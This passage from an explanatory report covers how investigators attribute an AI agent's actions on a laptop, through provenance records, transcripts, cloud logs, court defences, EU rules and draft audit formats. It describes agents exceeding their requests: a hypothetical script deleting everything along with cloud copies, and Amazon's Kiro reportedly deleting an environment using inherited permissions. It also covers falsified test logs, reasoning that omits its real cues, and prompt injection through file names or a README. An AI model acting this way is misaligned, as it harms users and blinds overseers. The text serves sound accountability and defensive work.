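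The records must come from different writers and cover different things. In another experiment, a program changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the log, so the record of model traffic also showed a pass. The second writer had separately recorded the test process's exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. The model provider's copies of the model calls are a further check, because the laptop's owner can't alter them. In one set of runs, these copies matched the second writer's record exactly for all 708 calls.

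Zhao proves that a second record is necessary. Suppose the only evidence is a log written by the agent's operator. The log would be the same whether the agent deleted nothing outside the project folder or deleted something outside it and the operator omitted the entry. A rule that never gives a wrong verdict must therefore return "unknown", however securely the operator signs the log. One independently recorded deletion outside the folder is enough to disprove the claim that the agent stayed inside it, but supporting the claim requires a record that would capture every such deletion. Zhao assumes that the operator may omit actions but never invents them, so the proofs don't cover attempts to frame an agent.

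The comparison would be harder on a laptop that the agent shares with a developer. Dai and colleagues ran each agent alone in a sandbox, where every process belonged to it. If the second writer also recorded the developer's commands, rm 301 might look like an action that the agent had left out of its log. The comparison would first need to exclude the developer's commands, using process ancestry or a separate account, and any mistakes in that step would affect the result.

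Tamper detection is weakest for the developer's own instructions. The check for invented log entries skips user prompts because no second source recorded them. A record of model traffic can show that the agent program sent the words "delete the drafts", but not that the developer typed them.

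## Using the record after an incident

After an incident, an investigator can use only the records that exist. On a laptop with an agent, these usually include the agent's own files. Gruber and Hilgert identified the traces one such agent leaves, in what they believe is the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant.

### What OpenClaw leaves on the disk

OpenClaw, the assistant they studied, runs continuously on its owner's machine. It takes requests through chat services such as Telegram and WhatsApp, and it can run commands, control a browser and send email. Gruber and Hilgert installed it in a virtual machine running Debian Linux and looked for traces as follows:

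1. They read the source code to see where the program might store data.
2. They saved an image, or complete copy, of the disk.
3. They carried out one known action, such as installing OpenClaw or sending it a request, and saved another image.
4. They compared the two images for files that had appeared or disappeared, or that had a new name, new contents or a new timestamp.
5. They filtered out changes that Debian makes by itself, opened the remaining files and checked the contents against what they had done.

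They repeated steps 3 to 5 for each action. With the resulting catalogue, an investigator in a real case needs only the final disk.

Most of the traces are in .openclaw, a hidden folder in the user's home folder. The most detailed is the session transcript, which contains the messages, the tool calls and their results, and whatever reasoning the model's provider supplies. Each result repeats the identifier of its tool call, so an investigator can match each result to its call exactly. OpenClaw also keeps a runtime log with the same identifiers. A tool call that appears in the log but not in the transcript suggests that someone edited the transcript.

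Gruber and Hilgert sort the evidence into five groups:

| Group | What it helps establish | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition | How the agent reached a decision | Reasoning text, changes of model |
| Identity and configuration | What the agent could do | Settings, permissions, personality files |
| Knowledge and recall | What the agent knew | Memory files, notes about the user |
| Communication | Who wrote to the agent, and what each party could see | Chat messages, attachments |
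| Actions and effects | What the agent did | Tool calls, results, scheduled jobs |

They checked the groups against published lists of traces from AutoGen, a framework for teams of agents, and from the ChatGPT phone app. Every trace fitted, but five groups this broad would probably fit most traces. The groups are more useful as a checklist. The earlier study of AutoGen had recovered nothing for the reasoning and action groups, partly because its investigators hadn't treated these as evidence to look for.

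Some traces can mislead. When the main agent gives a sub-agent a task, the sub-agent's transcript stores the instruction under the role "user", so an investigator could easily mistake it for one from the person. A transcript can also contain text the person never saw. With some models, OpenClaw forwards only the final answer, not the reasoning and tool details, so a warning in the transcript doesn't prove that anyone read it.

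Other traces disappear quickly. When OpenClaw starts, it deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old. An investigator who restarts the agent to inspect it could therefore destroy the log that would have exposed an edited transcript. Deleted conversations last longer, because OpenClaw only renames their transcripts.

### From direct instruction to "indeterminate"

To find out why the agent acted, an investigator works backward through the transcript from the tool call to a user's message, a memory entry, a scheduled job or the model's own reasoning. Gruber and Hilgert then classify the action on a scale with four values, illustrated here with the deletion of src/draft.txt:

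| Classification | Example |
|---|---|
| Directly instructed | The user wrote "delete src/draft.txt" |
| Interpretively derived | The user wrote "clean up the project", and the model decided that the draft was clutter |
| Autonomously initiated | The agent deleted the draft during a routine check, without any request |
| Indeterminate | The transcript for that hour is missing |

The scale describes who initiated an action, not whether they had the authority to. It also has no obvious place for prompt injection. If a hidden instruction in a README led to the deletion, the user didn't order it and the agent didn't come up with it on its own, so the investigator should name the README separately. Scheduled jobs also need care, because a job may run with no recent message from the user and still be something the user asked for weeks ago.

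The evidence for these classifications is incomplete. OpenClaw can store only the reasoning that the provider sends, which for leading models is often a summary or encrypted text. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash informative, but they cite research in which models often omitted from their stated reasoning the cues that had shaped their answers, so a stated reason for a deletion still needs checking.

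OpenClaw also doesn't keep the full context it sent to the model. An investigator can rebuild part of it, because the transcript includes the contents of files that the agent read or wrote through its tools. But if the user later changed one of those files by hand, the transcript won't show the change.

Rerunning the request is a poor substitute for the record, because the agent may behave differently. When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited HEARTBEAT.md, a file of tasks that the agent checks periodically. They attribute the differences to randomness in the model's output, small changes in the context and the replies of outside services. If an investigator repeats a request and gets a scheduled job, the agent may still have edited HEARTBEAT.md the first time. Settings files and folder layout did stay the same from run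 to run.

The study covered one version of one agent on one operating system, and it excluded network traffic and memory contents. It also didn't measure how often investigators classify actions correctly, which would matter most in a dispute.

### Reconstructing event C from three records

In the earlier version of event C, the agent wrote cleanup.sh and scheduled it, the developer added a folder to its list, and the job then emptied that folder. Suppose now that the developer had asked the agent to delete reports more than 30 days old, but the agent's script deletes everything in each listed folder. The developer doesn't notice this and adds a folder called results. The script also uses the developer's saved AWS login to delete the company's cloud copies.

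Three records cover different parts of the story:

| Time | System provenance | Agent's transcript | Cloud log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent program contacts the model | The developer's request for an hourly job that deletes old reports | Nothing |
| 10:01 | The agent's shell writes cleanup.sh and a schedule entry | A tool call with the full text of the script | Nothing |
| 10:30 | The developer's editor writes cleanup.sh | Nothing | Nothing |
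| 11:00 | Cron starts a shell, which opens cleanup.sh and starts rm and the AWS tool | Nothing | Deletions under the developer's name, with no agent marker |

The last entry assumes that the company has told CloudTrail to record operations on individual stored files, which it doesn't do by default. An investigator who starts from the missing cloud files could proceed like this:

1. **Find the process.** The cloud log gives the time, the caller's network address and the login. On the laptop, the AWS tool is the process that connected to AWS at that time. Several laptops may share an office's address, so a device serial number like the one in Steele's log entry would make this match much safer.
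2. **Trace it backward.** The AWS tool leads to a shell, then to cron, and from there to cleanup.sh and the schedule entry.
3. **Find who wrote the files.** The agent's shell wrote both at 10:01, and the developer's editor wrote the script again at 10:30.
4. **Separate the two contributions.** The transcript contains the agent's version of the script. Comparing it with the file now on the disk leaves one difference, the results folder.
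5. **Read the request.** The developer asked for old reports to go, not everything.

Step 4 works even if no recorder saved the earlier version of the file. Together the records give these answers:

| Question | Where the answer comes from | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Executor | System provenance | rm and the AWS tool, started by cron |
| Initiator | The transcript and the file's history | The model chose to delete everything in the listed folders, and the developer chose the results folder |
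| Authority | The request, any approval and the edit | The developer authorised deleting old reports, and probably old files in results, but not new ones |

The cloud log also proves that the deletions took effect and that AWS permitted them. That permission came with the developer's login, so it doesn't show that the developer wanted these files deleted.

The records could also conflict. The cloud entry has the developer's name and no agent marker, so it looks like the developer's own work. The investigator should prefer the provenance graph, because cron starts jobs without the agent's marker even when the agent wrote them.

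Comparing the graph with the transcript can reveal a gap in the graph. If the recorder had dropped the 10:30 write, the agent would appear to be the script's only author. But the script on disk would still differ from the one in the tool call, so the investigator would know that it had been changed, but not who changed it.

Mismatched clocks are a more ordinary problem. If the laptop's clock is two minutes slow, a job that the laptop records at 11:00 appears in the cloud log at 11:02. The investigator might then check the laptop's record at 11:02 and find the developer using the AWS tool for something else. Comparing the timestamps of an event that appears in both logs, such as a login, gives the difference between the clocks.

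Even with complete records, people could disagree about the blame. The job would have deleted only old files from results if the agent hadn't made its mistake, and it wouldn't have touched results at all if the developer hadn't made the edit. The records can show both contributions, but not how carefully the developer should have read the script.

### Language models as investigators

Few people can read a provenance graph with thousands of edges, so researchers have started giving parts of such graphs to language models. One system, OCR-APT, uses a model to turn suspicious activity into a written account of an attack. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) examined OCR-APT's published reports on a DARPA recording and found that the system had described routine maintenance as attacks. For instance, it interpreted a package backup script as fileless execution,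 privilege escalation and persistence.

Their own system, ANCHOR, gives the model information about what is normal on the computer:

1. A detector like the one in Kairos flags events whose type it predicts badly. It sets a separate limit for each type, because normal network receipts have far larger errors than normal file reads.
2. ANCHOR groups 15-minute windows that share rare patterns.
3. For each process in a window, the model receives the process's direct interactions, examples of normal behaviour on that computer and the strongest findings so far.
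4. The model labels the activity as likely benign, suspicious or highly suspicious. Suspicious activity gets a second check against normal profiles of the programs, files and addresses involved. If any of them has no profile, ANCHOR raises the label to highly suspicious.
5. Only highly suspicious findings go into the case file and the final report.

Zheng, He and colleagues ran ANCHOR and OCR-APT with the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, on two recordings. They counted how many known traces of the attack, such as malicious files and addresses, each system found, and how many it assigned to the right stage of the attack:

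| Recording | System | Traces found | Right stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | ANCHOR | 14 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| Cadets | OCR-APT | 7 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Theia | ANCHOR | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Theia | OCR-APT | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

Without the information about normal behaviour and earlier findings, ANCHOR found only seven of the 16 traces on Cadets, so most of its advantage there came from that information. Across all six recordings in the study, it found 54 of 84 traces and put 31 in the right stage. It did worst on Android, where it found 10 of 32. Investigating a day's log cost $0.67 to $1.31 in the two recordings above, compared with less than a cent for OCR-APT.

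That is cheap enough for everyday use, but ANCHOR got the stage right for only 37% of the traces, and the stage is a large part of what a report describes. The scores also don't count harmless items that ANCHOR wrongly included in a report, which are the errors that could lead to a false accusation.

Using ANCHOR on a laptop with an agent would expose two more weaknesses. A script that the agent has just written has no normal profile, so any suspicion about it would become strong. ANCHOR's developers also assume that nobody manipulates the model, but its prompt includes file names and command lines, which an agent or an intruder can choose. For example, a folder name could contain an instruction to treat what follows as maintenance.

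A model could still save a lot of time by drafting the timeline for event C. The investigator should then check every line against the recorded event it describes, especially any line that names a person.

### Two disputes at Amazon

Outsiders have difficulty dividing responsibility without provenance records, as in the dispute over whether Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused the December 2025 interruption.

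Amazon wrote in its reply to the Financial Times that the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions. It blamed a misconfigured role and argued that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant's mistake* (2026), citing the Financial Times, adds that Kiro normally needed approval from two people but had inherited its operator's elevated permissions.

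| Question | Unnamed employees | Amazon | Record that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | Kiro | AI tools were involved | Cloud log entries with the agent's session |
| Initiator | Kiro chose the deletion | "User error" | Kiro's transcript |
| Authority | Engineers let Kiro make the changes | The role allowed more than it should have | The role's settings and the approval history |

Amazon's argument about the role is reasonable, because an engineer with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment, but it doesn't show that an engineer would have chosen to. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon went further and called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence". To support that, it would need evidence that a person doing the same job would probably have made the same choice, and the first place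 to look would be Kiro's transcript.

A second dispute, about outages on Amazon's shopping site, followed within weeks. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, dates Amazon's public replies to 20 February and 11 March. In the March reply, Amazon wrote that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, and that that incident's cause was unrelated to AI.

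However, Fortune (2026), citing CNBC and the Financial Times, reports that internal documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. Someone removed the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss the trend. That person may have been trying to hide a cause or simply correcting an early guess. A version history with the editor's name and reason would help show which.

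The phrase "Gen-AI assisted" would also have been a poor finding, because it covers both an engineer who accepted one suggested line and an agent that planned and made the whole change.

### "The agent did it" as a defence

Criminal courts have faced a similar problem for more than 20 years. In the Trojan horse defence, the accused argues that malware on the computer carried out the acts without their knowledge.

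The evidence differed sharply in two British cases from 2003. Julian Green was charged over indecent images of children and cleared after an examiner found 11 Trojan horse programs on his computer. Aaron Caffrey was tried for an attack that disrupted computers at the Port of Houston in Texas. The prosecution's examiner found no trace of a Trojan horse, but Caffrey argued that one could have erased itself, and the jury acquitted him.

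An accused person with an agent on their laptop has a stronger defence than one who blames a hidden program that left no trace, because the agent is there and its purpose is to act under the user's account. The agent's unpredictability also helps the defence. If the prosecution repeats the same prompt and the agent behaves well, that doesn't prove it behaved well the first time.

But an agent normally leaves much better evidence than a Trojan horse. The prosecution can check whether the agent was running, whether its settings allowed the action and whether its transcript or the model provider's copies contain a matching tool call. The prompts could also show that the accused told the agent to do it.

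The effect of missing evidence depends on the setting. Prosecutors must prove a criminal case beyond reasonable doubt, so a record that lists the initiator as "unknown" favours the accused. An employer can often act on weaker evidence, and an employee may have less access to the logs than a defendant would.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some of these records, but only for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or in running critical infrastructure. Its main duties here are:

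| Duty | Who has it | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) | The provider | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life |
| Retention (Articles 19 and 26) | The provider and the organisation using the system | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
| Incident reports (Article 73) | The provider | Report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner in the gravest cases |

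The reporting limit falls to ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. That rule would suit any agent investigation, since an update or even a restart can destroy evidence.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. As The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

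An ordinary coding agent probably won't be high-risk under the Act, and losing a folder of results is unlikely to count as a serious incident. Even where the Act applies, it requires a traceable record of how the system worked, but has no general requirement to separate the system's actions from its user's on the same computer. The investigator's software may face stricter rules than the agent, because the Act's high-risk list includes AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour.

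### Draft formats for audit records

The Act doesn't prescribe a log format for agents. In March, *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposed one to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Each record identifies the agent, its version, the session, the type of action and the outcome, and a hash chain links the records. Sharif recommends keeping them for 12 months for high-risk systems and six months for others. A busy agent with 10,000 records a day would produce 10 to 20 MB of logs daily, far less than a log of system calls.

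The format would be of limited help with event C. Each record's "parent" is the record before it, not the event that caused it. The format has no mandatory field for the person who made the request, although an optional one covers a person who overrides the agent. The developer's edit would be missing. Sharif's draft also wrongly attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12.

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) comes closer to answering the three questions about executor, initiator and authority. In the May draft, the user's software, the agent and the outside service each keep their own records, and a shared identifier connects those records. The record of an action points to the request that motivated the action, so an investigator doesn't have to match the two by time. Separate records cover delegation to another agent and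 changes in permission.

Their sample records, though only illustrations, happen to show why the last kind matters. In one record, an agent with permission to write to the calendar creates an event at 10:00. In another from the same task, the user grants that permission at 10:02. In a real case, an investigator would have to ask how the agent could write to the calendar two minutes before the user approved it.

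The design would identify the request behind cleanup.sh, but the schedule would also have to keep the shared identifier until 11:00. The user's records cover prompts and approvals but not ordinary typing in an editor, so the 10:30 edit would again be missing. Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't deal with a service that refuses to keep records, or with operators who all collude.

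The IETF hasn't adopted either format as a standard. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked for a session on the subject, arguing that existing mechanisms make it hard to establish who initiated an action and under which authority. The IETF declined the request in July but held an AUDIT session at IETF 127 in San Francisco in November 2026. The agenda excluded presentations of particular solutions and gave most of the time to use cases and the scope of a possible working group, so the discussion was still about what to standardise.

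### The privacy objection

Records detailed enough to establish why an agent acted also reveal a lot about its user. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, gives the example of someone looking for a flight. Their browsing records might show visits to several airlines, but their instructions to an agent might show that they have a medical condition, a limited budget and a job interview that their employer doesn't know about.

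Flanagan is especially concerned about identifiers that let different services connect one person's activities. Such identifiers make Kuehlewind and Birkholz's records easy to join, so the objection applies to those records too. Flanagan also points out that a service can check whether an agent has authority for an action without learning who granted that authority.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz accept much of this and suggest several remedies. An agent could use a different identifier with each service, or encrypt a single shared identifier so that only an auditor can read it. A company could replace the history of a task with a meaningless code before the request leaves its network. Public logs could hold only a hash of a conversation, with the text stored elsewhere. They note that such a log would still show that an interaction took place and when.

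Sharif goes further and forbids raw inputs and outputs in the audit log, which stores hashes of them instead. This protects long conversations well but makes the log much less useful by itself. An investigator could confirm that a saved prompt is the original, but couldn't learn what the prompt was if nobody had saved it.

Hashes protect short commands poorly. If a project has 10,000 files, anyone with the log could hash a delete command for each file in well under a second and see which one matches the logged hash. Adding a secret random value to each command before hashing it would prevent this, as long as the value stays out of the log.

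People may also have a right to have their data erased. Sharif's format replaces an erased record with a "tombstone" that keeps the time, the type of action and the old hash, so the rest of the chain still passes its check. But someone who controls the log could replace an embarrassing tool call with a tombstone and give privacy as the reason. Requiring a second party to approve each erasure would make that harder.

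A company could reduce the intrusion by storing prompts separately from process records and opening the prompts only in a dispute. Both the developer and the employer should be able to ask for them to be opened. In event C, the prompt shows what the developer was working on, but it is also the best evidence that they asked the agent to delete only old reports.
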